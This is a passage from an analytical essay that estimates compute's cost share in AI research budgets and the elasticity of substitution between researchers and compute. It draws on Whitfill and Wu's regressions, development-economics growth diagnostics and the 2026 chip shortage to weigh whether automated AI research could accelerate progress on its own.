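Ho and Whitfill use the share to ask whether AI progress could sustain itself through better software alone. Their estimate of compute's share rises to about 75% when they count only research staff, include stock pay and take a broader view of research and development, but they settle on 67%. Automated researchers add to labor but not to experiment compute, so in a Cobb-Douglas function only labor's third of the return to research counts. That cuts their estimated return from about 0.95 to 0.3, far below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

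The same 67% appears in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long people need for them. Halving compute growth would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. This result barely depends on the cost share. With the growth rates that Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI, a compute share of one third still gives a slowdown of 38%, because training compute slows along with experiment compute.

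### What the budget figures cover

The $1 billion figure for research compute is uncertain because, as Josh You of Epoch AI reports, OpenAI had spread this cost over several years. He assumes two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. OpenAI also reported $3 billion for training compute. Outsiders don't know how it separates training from research, so he adds the two to get $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute. He also estimated the 10% share for final training runs, from rental prices and the size of the runs behind OpenAI's released models.

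That leaves $4.5 billion for experiments and other research. Salaries were $0.7 billion, so compute's share of the two combined is 87% rather than 59%. But the salaries exclude stock, and stock pay of $2.4 billion would bring the share back to 59%. OpenAI has since given its staff of about 4,000 an average of $1.5 million each in stock, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. At that rate, 1,600 people would receive $2.4 billion. The compute figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

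Epoch AI has since broken down the spending of three more companies, including stock pay. The table also shows the share of R&D compute that went to final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated these shares over slightly longer periods in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two | Final training runs' share of R&D compute |
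|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $0.7 billion (without stock) | 88% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at least 59% | unknown |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, provide the most reliable numbers because they had to publish detailed accounts before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Excluding final training runs, compute's share is about 70% at both. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections, which do not separate staff from other costs, so its $2.9 billion is an upper limit on staff spending.

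Chips that run AI researchers are counted as compute in these budgets, although they do the work of research labor. Suppose a company spends $75 million on research chips and $25 million on staff. If a fifth of the chips run AI researchers, labor spending is actually $40 million, and the elasticity to experiment compute is 0.60 rather than 0.75. No company has published this split. OpenAI's July 2026 statement about a 100-fold rise in coding inference gives only an upper bound. Coding inference cannot exceed 100% of research compute, so its share was at most 1% six months earlier.

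The missing number, inference's share of research spending, matters for forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research effort by about 15%. By the cost-share rule, the gain per point is the inference share multiplied by γ, which measures how much better each AI researcher becomes. They put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so a model one point better is equivalent to 16% to 35% more copies of the old one. To reach the 15% threshold, inference would have to take at least half of the research budget, and they think its share is still low.

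Even less is known about spending on data. Cunningham and colleagues found few estimates for AI companies and suggest piecing some together from the sales of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Part of the cost is counted in other categories, since companies use R&D compute to generate synthetic data. Much of the text that models are trained on came free from the web, so its share of costs is close to zero however much the models depend on it.

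Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track the capital share of their R&D spending, their headcount and how they divide their compute. They consider all three relatively easy to measure and suggest that governments collect the spending and compute figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

### When market prices mislead

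An input's price can be far below its shadow price, and free web text is an extreme case. The derivation still works if the shadow price replaces the market price. In the OpenAI example, if an extra hour on a chip was worth three times its rent, compute's elasticity was 3/3.7, or 0.81. If instead an extra researcher was worth five times the salary, labor's elasticity was 3.5/4.5, or 0.78. The budget is the same in both cases. An input that is 3% of the budget can have an elasticity of 0.38 if its last unit is worth twenty times its price.

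Long contracts make the market price hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that some renters of H100 chips are renewing at the rates they agreed two or three years earlier, while the price of a new one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Raising the value of OpenAI's research compute by the same proportion would increase its share from 59% to 66%. Accounting for volume discounts would lower the share. If a large buyer pays $2 an hour on average but only $1.50 for its last chips, compute's share should fall from 59% to 52%.

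Slow hiring also distorts spending on researchers. Suppose a company has 100 researchers at $1 million each, and the next one will only join for $1.05 million. If the existing 100 then demand the same pay, the new researcher costs the company $6.05 million. A company in that position stops hiring while researchers are still worth far more than their pay, so its payroll understates their elasticity. Headcount also lags behind what the company wants, because recruiting takes months.

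Finally, companies buy chips years ahead, based on the revenue they expect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that his company was spending somewhat less than some rivals. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that Anthropic had underestimated the growth in demand. If so, its budget reflected a mistaken forecast. For companies that don't optimize, Cunningham and colleagues accept a weaker reading of the rule, in which cost shares reveal what a company believes its inputs are worth. Outsiders need other evidence to tell whether that belief is right.

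### Four tests from development economics

Economists who study poor countries have the same difficulty, because governments often ration credit, electricity or foreign currency. In 2005 Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco proposed growth diagnostics, a method for governments that receive long lists of recommended reforms and can carry out only a few. It looks for the traces that a particular shortage would leave. A handbook that Hausmann wrote with Bailey Klinger and Rodrigo Wagner in 2008 sets out four tests of whether a constraint binds:

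- Its shadow price is high.
- Easing it moves output.
- People go out of their way to get around it.
- Those who need it least do best, as camels outnumber hippos in a desert.

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco contrasted Brazil with El Salvador. Brazilian firms paid very high interest rates and borrowed abroad whenever they could, which pointed to a shortage of finance. El Salvador had low interest rates and easy access to credit, yet firms invested little, so the economists concluded that it lacked profitable investment opportunities.

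The World Bank tried the method in about a dozen countries, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, begins its country programs with a similar analysis. But no study appears to have checked whether countries that eased the constraint grew faster than countries that worked on something else. Brazil's growth roughly doubled after 2004, when a commodity boom brought in foreign money. That fits the diagnosis, but the boom also made exporting more profitable and raised growth in neighboring countries. In El Salvador, a joint analysis with the American government in 2011 identified crime and low productivity in traded goods as the constraints, and it is hard to know whether the country had changed or the analysts disagreed. The method is more reliable for ruling out a constraint. For example, it is difficult to argue that a lack of finance holds back a country where banks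 have money to lend at low rates.

### Compute and the 2026 shortage

The H100's rent rose by almost 40%, although chip rents normally fall as better chips arrive. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected it to drop as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips became available. Blackwell rents rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months, according to Tunguz (2026). SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has an interest in the story, but Epoch AI also estimated that chip rents rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. The shadow price was probably higher than the rent, because providers had no chips left to rent on demand and had already booked all capacity due before August or September.

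Part of the increase came from higher costs. Memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised their own prices by even more, and some operators delayed new clusters. Most of the new demand came from AI's users rather than from research. Epoch AI estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that the number of tokens, the units of text that models process, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them grew 3.4-fold. User demand still affects research because a company's researchers and its paying users compete for the same chips.

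Anthropic rented a whole data center, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025. Smaller renters split up their clusters and sublet them. CoreWeave, a large cloud provider, began requiring three-year contracts from small customers, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Some AI companies agreed to pay more than 20% of a contract in advance. OpenAI's finance chief said the company was passing up projects for lack of compute.

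It is harder to establish whether easing the shortage raises output. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third. Anthropic's progress sped up in the same year, but METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much of that the added compute explains. American export controls, which forced a shortage on Chinese developers, offer a separate comparison.

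If compute is the constraint, the companies that need the least of it should do best. Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in 2025, yet its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This could mean that compute is scarce and Anthropic won by getting more out of fewer chips, or that chips weren't decisive. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how much compute Anthropic's methods require, which we can't infer from its spending.

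Companies with much less compute have not pulled ahead. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying the leaders probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute, partly because a new training run takes about three months, during which the leaders keep improving.

### Whether money is behind the shortage

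What looks like a shortage of chips could be a shortage of money to pay for them, and interest rates help show which. Hutcheson traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of the debt to buy Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which profits from each chip sold, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that. The largest part of the covered debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise pays 8.5%.

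Paying the higher rate on the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year, less than 2% of Anthropic's annualized compute spending in late 2026. Without Broadcom's promise, lenders might want more than 8.5% for such a large sum. But the gap between the two rates is an upper limit on what the promise was worth, because the cheaper debt is also repaid first. Borrowing on a supplier's credit is a workaround and a sign that money was not freely available, but a constraint that a company can get around this cheaply is a weak one.

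Physical limits look like a stronger constraint than borrowing. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, blamed long waits for hardware, slow construction and a lack of available electricity through 2026. Sites with permits and large power connections are scarcer than borrowed money, which is why Anthropic's program uses five sites from several developers.

### Researchers

AI researchers are paid extremely well. OpenAI's average stock award is 34 times the typical level at other large technology companies before they went public. In 2025, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* argued that compute had become more abundant and took the huge offers to star researchers as evidence that talent had replaced it as the bottleneck, but chips were sold out within about a year.

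High pay is weak evidence that researchers matter more than chips. When the two are complements, more chips make each researcher more valuable, so companies' large purchases of compute push up pay. Stock awards also rise with the company's share price. And much of the bidding is for people who already work at a rival. Quartz compares it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company has to match the others' offers. A researcher who changes companies can be worth millions to the new employer while adding little to the field, so a shortage of talent could limit one company's progress without limiting the industry's.

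Meta came close to testing what happens when a company eases a talent shortage. In 2025 it offered top researchers enormous pay packages, but it also promised them industry-leading amounts of compute, so any gain couldn't be attributed to talent alone. In May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as trying to catch up. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one company and new teams need time to produce a model.

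AI agents are the clearest workaround for a shortage of researchers. OpenAI's coding inference grew 100-fold, as one would expect if the company were short of human researchers, but this would also happen if agents became good enough to be worth their cost. Agents run on chips, so using them to relieve a shortage of researchers makes the shortage of compute worse. Nobody seems to have ranked AI companies by how much they depend on star researchers, so we can't yet tell whether those that depend least do best.

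### Data

Data has no public price index like the one for chips, so we have to infer its shadow price from what people do to get it. Anthropic accused MiniMax of distillation, saying it had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train its own. Companies also use compute to generate synthetic data. Both practices can be signs of a data shortage, but Denain and Wu treat distillation as a way to skip expensive experiments by learning what already works for the leaders. On that view, MiniMax's alleged distillation was a way around a shortage of compute.

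Outsiders can't easily see the effect of having more data, because AI companies add data, chips and new methods together. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to differ by type of data. Better filtering of web text, such as removing duplicates, probably helps only once. Spending may more readily increase the supply of data for the later stages of training, and AI systems could help produce that data.

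To test whether data is the constraint, comparing the subjects that need it most and least works better than comparing companies. In software, games and mathematics, a computer can check many answers, so a model can learn from its own attempts with fewer human-made examples. If these narrow capabilities speed up first, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, that would fit a shortage of human-made data. But automatic checking also makes experiments quicker to judge, and AI companies themselves have the most to gain from software, so faster progress there could have other causes.

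## Estimating how well research labor can replace compute

Economists usually estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, from how buyers respond when relative prices change, because it can't be determined from a budget. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers since the mid-2010s. If AI companies responded by giving each researcher far more compute, the two inputs are probably substitutes. If they hardly changed the mix, the two are probably complements.

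Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute at AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. From the same data, they got 2.58 when they counted all research compute and about zero when they counted the number of large experiments that compute could run.

### The regression and its data

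Whitfill and Wu assume that a company wants a given amount of research effort at the lowest cost, and that a CES function turns experiment compute (E) and research labor (L) into effort. Write w for a researcher's pay and r for the price of a unit of computation. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar adds the same effort whichever input it buys. Taking logarithms of that condition gives:

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

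If σ is 2 and pay doubles relative to the price of computation, compute per researcher quadruples. So σ is the slope of a line fitted to compute per researcher against relative pay, both in logarithms. Each company gets its own constant, so the slope depends only on how each company changed over time, and a company that has always had unusually many chips doesn't tilt the line.

The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. (These years add up to 25 observations, though the main regressions have 27.) None of the variables is a direct measurement of what the formula calls for:

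| Variable | How Whitfill and Wu built it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labor (L) | Headcounts from the business database PitchBook | Includes operations and product staff |
| Pay (w) | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018, otherwise job postings, salary websites and news | Much guesswork outside the accounts |
| Training compute (T) | Epoch AI's estimates for all models a company released in a year | Repeats the previous year's figure if there was no major release |
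| Experiment compute (E) | One third of T, from OpenAI's reported spending in 2024 | Same ratio for every company and year |
| Price of computation (r) | Rent of the chips a company probably used, per operation | Guesswork about which chips |

Most of these errors wouldn't affect the estimated slope if they stayed constant. If 40% of a company's staff have always been researchers, L is too high by the same factor every year and the constant term absorbs the difference. The same is true of experiment compute, where the error is very large. By this method, OpenAI's experiments in 2023 and 2024 used about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost around $30 million, but the company spent $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. If the gap was always about that large, the slope is unaffected. If it widened as the company grew, compute per researcher rose faster than the data show.

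The method also assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of researchers and chips. Suppose that doubling a company's researchers would speed up its progress 1.5x and doubling its chips only 1.18x. The elasticities are then 0.58 and 0.24, and the company should spend about 2.4 times as much on researchers as on chips. If it instead spends a quarter as much on researchers as on chips, its ratio is off by a factor of nine or ten. If that gap stayed the same over time, the regression's constant would again absorb it. But hiring became harder to scale after 2021, when OpenAI and Anthropic began growing very fast, and in this regression a company that buys chips because it cannot absorb more people looks like one that can easily substitute chips for people.

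### What the regressions found

In the alternative version, Whitfill and Wu replace E with N = xE/T, the number of experiments the company could run at the size of its largest models. The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the frontier model is just as informative, x is 1,000. The value of x does not affect the estimate of σ as long as it stays fixed.

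Their estimates, with standard errors in brackets, are:

| Data or change | σ with total compute | σ with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices adjusted | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

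A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is well within one standard error of zero. Whitfill and Wu also calculated larger standard errors, 0.66 and 0.42, to allow for the guesswork in the data. Even with these, the main estimates lie about two and a half standard errors from 1, on opposite sides, so either one alone could give a reader decent statistical grounds for confidence in the wrong answer.

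For the years since 2020, which are the most like the present, the total-compute estimate is less than one standard error above 1. This is too imprecise to tell whether research labor and compute are substitutes or complements.

Under the equal-weight formula, ten times the labor on the same chips would make algorithmic progress 4.6 times as fast if σ is 2.58, but no faster if σ is 0.

### Why counting experiments reverses the result

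For example, suppose that over some years a company's pay per researcher stays the same while the price of computation falls to a tenth of what it was. The company's largest training run and its experiment compute each grow 1,000-fold, and its staff grows tenfold.

When total compute is the input, compute per researcher has risen 100-fold while computation has become ten times cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The elasticity of substitution is therefore σ = ln 100 / ln 10 = 2, so research labor and compute are substitutes.

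If the input is frontier-sized experiments, the company can run as many as before, because its chips and the size of an experiment grew by the same factor. It has ten times as many researchers, so experiments per researcher have fallen to a tenth. Each experiment uses 1,000 times the computation at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much. That makes σ = ln 10 / ln 100 = 0.5, so research labor and frontier-sized experiments are complements.

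In both calculations, spending on compute rose 100-fold and payroll tenfold, but the conclusion depends on whether the company is buying computation, which became cheaper, or experiments, which became more expensive. If an input takes a larger share of the budget as it becomes cheaper, buyers must be using it in place of something else. If its share grows even though it becomes more expensive, buyers must find it hard to replace.

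The reversal does not depend on these numbers. If experiment compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, and frontier-sized experiments have become more expensive relative to pay, then any two dates that give a σ above 1 for total compute must give one below 1 for experiments. Let p, t and h be the logarithmic growth of w/r, training compute and headcount between those dates. Then σ is (t − h)/p for total compute and h/(t − p) for experiments. The first is above 1 exactly when t − p is greater than h, which is also when the second is below 1.

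The actual regression is a little more flexible, because it treats training compute as a separate variable:

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

This equation can be checked, because the coefficient on ln T should equal 1 − σ, or about 1.1 here. Whitfill and Wu do not report it.

They do point out a larger problem, that a constant ratio of experiment to training compute fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments by assumption. Since E is T/3 in their data, the left side of the equation is ln T − ln L plus a constant. Because ln T also appears on the right, this leaves only headcount to explain. An estimate near zero means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies' total staff hardly changed with relative prices. Total staff includes salespeople and product teams, whose numbers probably rose after ChatGPT's release for reasons that had little to do with experiments.

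This also weakens the main argument for preferring the experiment version. Whitfill and Wu reason that if the total-compute equation were right, adding training compute to it should not change the slope, but the slope collapses. However, experiment compute is a third of training compute in the data, so training compute makes up most of the total compute that the equation is meant to explain. Adding it would change the slope even if the total-compute equation were right. The experiment version's close fit, which accounts for 98% of the variation, is partly due to the same overlap. Whitfill and Wu say that it is unclear which version is correct and that the total-compute version has better data.

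One estimate in the table falls below 1, unlike the rest. Better algorithms let the same chips do more, so the effective price of computation has fallen faster than chip rental prices. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted for this, assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the total-compute estimate fell to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies a limit on the gain from unlimited labor, which would be roughly 330x with equal weights.

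The adjustment probably goes too far. The table's note mentions only a change to prices, but if algorithms make each chip do more, each researcher also has more effective compute. If the invented company's algorithms became 100 times as efficient, adjusting prices alone would lower its σ from 2 to 0.67, while adjusting the quantity of compute as well would give 1.33. Adding the same growth to both sides moves the slope toward 1 but never past it. The experiment version is unaffected because efficiency raises E and T equally and cancels out.

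The last row of the table deals with reverse causation. If AI researchers become more productive, companies may pay them more and also give each of them more chips, which would look like a response to prices in the regression. To avoid this, Whitfill and Wu use only the part of pay that moves with local wages for skilled work, which AI research should not affect. The results barely change. But in the experiment version, local wages predict the relative price only weakly (the first-stage F-statistic is 9.9, against a customary minimum of 10), so the check provides little evidence there.

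### Borrowing a value from manufacturing

Before this estimate, people who needed σ for AI research had to use values from elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* used a value of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that AI systems improving their own software would soon run short of compute, and that the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

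Epoch AI admitted that no good estimate existed for AI research and that its own evidence was weak. It had two other reasons for suspecting that research labor and compute are complements. First, among the kinds of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each around 3x to 4x a year. Second, decades of automating researchers' programming, first with software libraries and then with language models, had not led to explosive scientific progress. This second reason concerns how well one research task replaces another, which is a different σ from the one between researchers and chips.

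The manufacturing number itself is unusually careful work. Oberfield and Raval (2020), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used census records of American factories to see whether plants in high-wage areas use more capital per worker. Wages can be high in a place because its industries are productive, which would spoil the comparison. So they relied on wage differences that stem from the supply of workers, such as those due to a pleasant climate. They found a σ of 0.3 to 0.5 for a single plant. A whole sector is more flexible because plants that use much capital gain customers from the others when wages rise:

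σ(sector) = (1 − χ) σ(plant) + χε

ε is the elasticity of demand, or how readily customers switch between plants. χ runs from 0, when all plants use the same mix of capital and labor, to 1, when each uses only one of them. This reallocation between plants accounts for about a third of the sector's elasticity of substitution, bringing it to between 0.5 and 0.7.

A single AI company resembles a manufacturing plant more than a whole sector, so anyone who applies manufacturing estimates to Anthropic or OpenAI should arguably use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 to 0.5. That would cap the gain from unlimited labor at 1.3x to 2x instead of 5x. This cap seems too low, because it implies that no amount of brilliant help could more than double a company's pace. So the manufacturing estimates either need a better justification or don't apply to AI companies.

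Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks, thinks the manufacturing estimate of σ does not carry over to AI research. He expects σ there to lie between 0.83 and 1, compared with the range of 0.45 to 0.87 he was given for the wider economy. This is partly because the economic estimates compare firms that have more workers with firms that have fewer, and do not cover workers who become smarter or think faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would go 6x faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. If labor and compute have equal weights, the manufacturing value of σ = 0.7 limits the speedup from unlimited labor to 5x, so that value and the researchers' guesses cannot both be right.

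Davidson also argues that a company has several ways to make progress and will choose whichever depends least on compute. It might learn from small experiments, design better ones, or build better software around existing models. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Houthakker gave a formal version of this argument in 1955, showing that an economy can behave like a Cobb-Douglas function, with σ = 1, even if every producer in it uses inputs in fixed proportions. Likewise, each of a company's research projects could need a fixed amount of compute per researcher while the company stays flexible by choosing different projects. Oberfield and Raval similarly find that σ falls between their baseline estimate and 1 when they let firms adopt new technology.

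Davidson relies most on an argument that infers σ from intuitions about the maximum speed-up. He considers it implausible that unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress by less than 10x, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up by less than 30x. A ceiling of about 30x requires a σ of 0.83, so he argues that σ must be at least that high. Because this value is derived from his intuition about the ceiling, it is not evidence for that intuition. It is only as reliable as the thought experiments behind it, on which AI researchers' answers differ by more than a factor of ten.

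The difference between σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 starts to matter somewhat before labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude, the point he gives. With 1,000 times the labor, progress speeds up 10x at σ = 0.83 and 32x at σ = 1.

### A world whose only computer is an abacus

Ryan Greenblatt objects to how people use the CES formula, whatever σ they choose. He imagines a world where AI companies have all their present employees, but the only compute is one person with an abacus, doing perhaps one operation every ten seconds. Someone there could take σ = 0.7 and equal weights and conclude that even chips doing 10^15 operations a second would speed up AI research only about fivefold. That conclusion is absurd, but people use the same reasoning to claim that unlimited labor could speed up today's companies only fivefold, since the formula treats labor and compute alike.

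Davidson replied that people in that world would not assume the two inputs were balanced, because they could see that another researcher would add almost nothing with no compute to use, while more compute would be extremely valuable. The ceiling of five holds only if neither input is very scarce at the start. In today's companies, high salaries and researchers' constant requests for chips suggest that both inputs still matter.

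The formula supports Davidson here. If researchers and modern chips are in balance, a company with an abacus has 10^16 times too little compute, and at σ = 0.7 it would progress about 2 × 10^15 times faster with the chips. The abacus example is therefore consistent with complementarity and, like SlowCorp, shows that the ceiling depends on how close today's companies are to balance.

History is stronger evidence against an estimate of 0.7. Greenblatt estimates that compute for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the number of people working on frontier AI by three or four, so the ratio of compute to labor has grown by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. At σ = 0.7, that would make labor 50 to 140 times as influential relative to compute as it was in 2012. If labor and compute are in balance now, adding researchers in 2012 would have been almost useless,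 and if they were in balance in 2012, companies are now wasting nearly all the money they spend on chips. Greenblatt finds neither believable. He also notes that if the two are complements, companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but they have done the opposite.

One reply is that compute per researcher should have changed because relative prices did. Unless two inputs are perfect complements, buyers shift toward the one that gets relatively cheaper, so the growth in compute per researcher has to be compared with the change in prices to estimate how well labor can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu's regression makes this comparison.

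The reply is correct about method, but it does not make σ = 0.7 plausible. For σ = 0.7 to produce the change in the ratio of compute to researchers, compute would need to have become between 500,000 and 14 million times cheaper relative to researchers since 2012, or about 3x cheaper each year. For σ = 2.58, a factor of 35 to 90 would be enough, or 1.3x to 1.4x a year. The total-compute estimate came out high because prices changed much less than quantities.

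Davidson accepted that the history is evidence against low substitution between researchers and total compute. He thought it was weaker evidence if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number per company has hardly grown. The increasing compute needed for each experiment would also explain why companies' compute budgets have grown.

His essay for Forethought gives an argument against this position. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it used to. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed. One reply is that the number of experiments each company can run may matter more than the world total. A company that spends 100 times as much on each model as it once did can still devote the same share of its compute to experiments a thousandth the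 size of its full training runs, and so learn as much from them as before.

The assumption that only near-frontier experiments matter also implies that a company with far slower and weaker researchers than today's would have no use for more chips, since its staff could not keep up with the experiments it could already run. Davidson himself found this hard to accept, because such a company could still use more chips to automate the search for better designs or run all its tests at full size.

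### What economists know about such estimates

A defender of σ = 0.7 could still argue that better tools have made researchers so much more productive since 2012 that effective labor has kept pace with chips, leaving the ratio between them roughly unchanged. The usual data can't test this claim. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that σ cannot be recovered from a history of output, inputs and marginal products alone, because a change in technology that favors one input can always produce the same data as a response to prices.

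To see this, let a and b stand for the productivity of compute and of labor. The condition for the cheapest mix becomes:

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) ln(a/b) + constant

The invented company's compute per researcher rose 100-fold while the relative price rose tenfold. These changes fit a σ of 2 exactly if a/b did not change, and a σ of 0.5 exactly if a/b fell by a factor of 1,000.

Now suppose a unit of compute becomes less productive as models grow, because a useful experiment has to be as large as the model it informs. Then a is x/T, and it fell 1,000-fold when training runs grew 1,000-fold. Substituting x/T for a gives Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiment version of the equation. Their two definitions of compute are therefore two assumptions about how technology has changed, and the reversal is an example of what Diamond and his co-authors proved. More years of the same kind of data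 would not settle which assumption is right.

Solving this problem requires price changes unrelated to technology. Oberfield and Raval had data on thousands of factories, where local wages differed for reasons like the weather. AI has only a handful of companies, which rent similar chips at similar prices, and those prices fell in the same years as the companies learned to train larger models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose randomizing compute budgets, which would create the missing variation.

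Economists have often taken the easier approach of assuming a particular pattern of technical change, but their estimates vary widely. Oberfield and Raval list estimates of σ between capital and labor from 0.5 to 1.6. After decades of work with national accounts far better than any data available for AI companies, economists still disagree about whether this σ is above 1.

Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, simulated data from economies with a known σ and a known bias in technology, then checked which estimation methods recovered those values. Such a test validates a method only for economies like the simulated ones. They concluded that estimation is feasible under certain conditions, which was more optimistic than most economists had been. Estimating the production function together with the conditions for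 the cheapest mix of inputs worked better than single-equation methods, and it worked better still when every variable was expressed relative to a reference point.

Whitfill and Wu use a single equation. Estimating the production function as well would improve on this, but it would require a yearly measure of each company's algorithmic progress, and no public record of that exists. Their Monte Carlo simulations add noise to the data to measure uncertainty, but do not test whether the method recovers a known σ. The invented company allows a rough check, which shows that each method gives the right answer only if its own assumption holds. The total-compute method returns 2 if the company's true σ is 0.5 for frontier-sized experiments, and a comparison of experiments returns 0.5 if the true σ is 2 for total compute.

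Publication bias can also distort estimates of σ. Sebastian Gechert and co-authors found that some results in the literature on capital and labor were more likely than others to be published. Correcting for this bias and for choices of method lowered the average σ from about 0.9 to about 0.3. A typical value from that literature is therefore probably too high a starting point for AI research. Testing for the same bias in estimates for AI research will require many more of them, though Whitfill and Wu did publish both of their contradictory estimates.

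### Models in which σ matters less

In Whitfill and Wu's model, σ strongly affects whether progress explodes when AI does the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Algorithms improve at the rate Ȧ = θA^φ F^λ, where F is research effort, φ measures how past progress affects the next improvement, λ allows for duplicated work and θ is a constant. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ exceeds 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually reaches a ceiling, and progress explodes only when φ exceeds 1. They find a φ above 1 implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

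This result assumes that better algorithms give a company more AI researchers but not more experiments. If doubling efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1. The value of σ matters again if efficiency improves more slowly for experiments than for AI researchers, because when the two inputs are complements, the slower-growing one limits research effort.

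Another 2026 model also holds physical compute constant but tracks the stock of ideas over time. A CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment, while an explosion depends on how accumulated ideas affect later research. When AIs do all the research, the equation reduces to Ȧ = cA^s. The exponent s is the sum of how much ideas stretch the available compute and how much they improve AI researchers, minus how much harder new ideas become to find. Progress explodes if s exceeds 1. This test is simpler than debating σ, but it assumes σ = 1 because the model multiplies the inputs together. The most important term is the effect of new ideas on the quality of AI researchers, which nobody can measure yet.

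In Tadepalli's model of efficiency and capability, σ describes how well research tasks replace one another when AI can do some of them and people must do the rest. He sets it at 0.61, the value in an economic model built by Epoch AI, and lets it range from 0 to 0.83. He finds that learning its exact value would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress becomes self-sustaining, while learning the rate at which AI becomes more efficient would remove 45%.

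The return to efficiency does not depend on σ. The return to capability contains the factor 1/(1 − σ), but even at σ = 0 it would fall only from 3.45 to about 1.35, still above the threshold of 1. As AI takes over more tasks, people concentrate on the ones that remain. If AI could do 90% of the work in unlimited amounts, the same human team would get ten times as much research done with perfect complements (σ = 0), and about 370 times as much at σ = 0.61.

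The 2% figure is about substitution between AI and human labor. Epoch AI, Davidson and Greenblatt are arguing about how well either kind of labor can replace chips for experiments, which Tadepalli's model leaves out.

For those chips, it again matters which experiments count. Better algorithms also raise the effective size of a company's largest models, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same, and σ matters as much as it did in Whitfill and Wu's original model. A company could avoid this, at least for a while, by keeping its largest models at the same capability and using the efficiency gains to run more experiments at that level.

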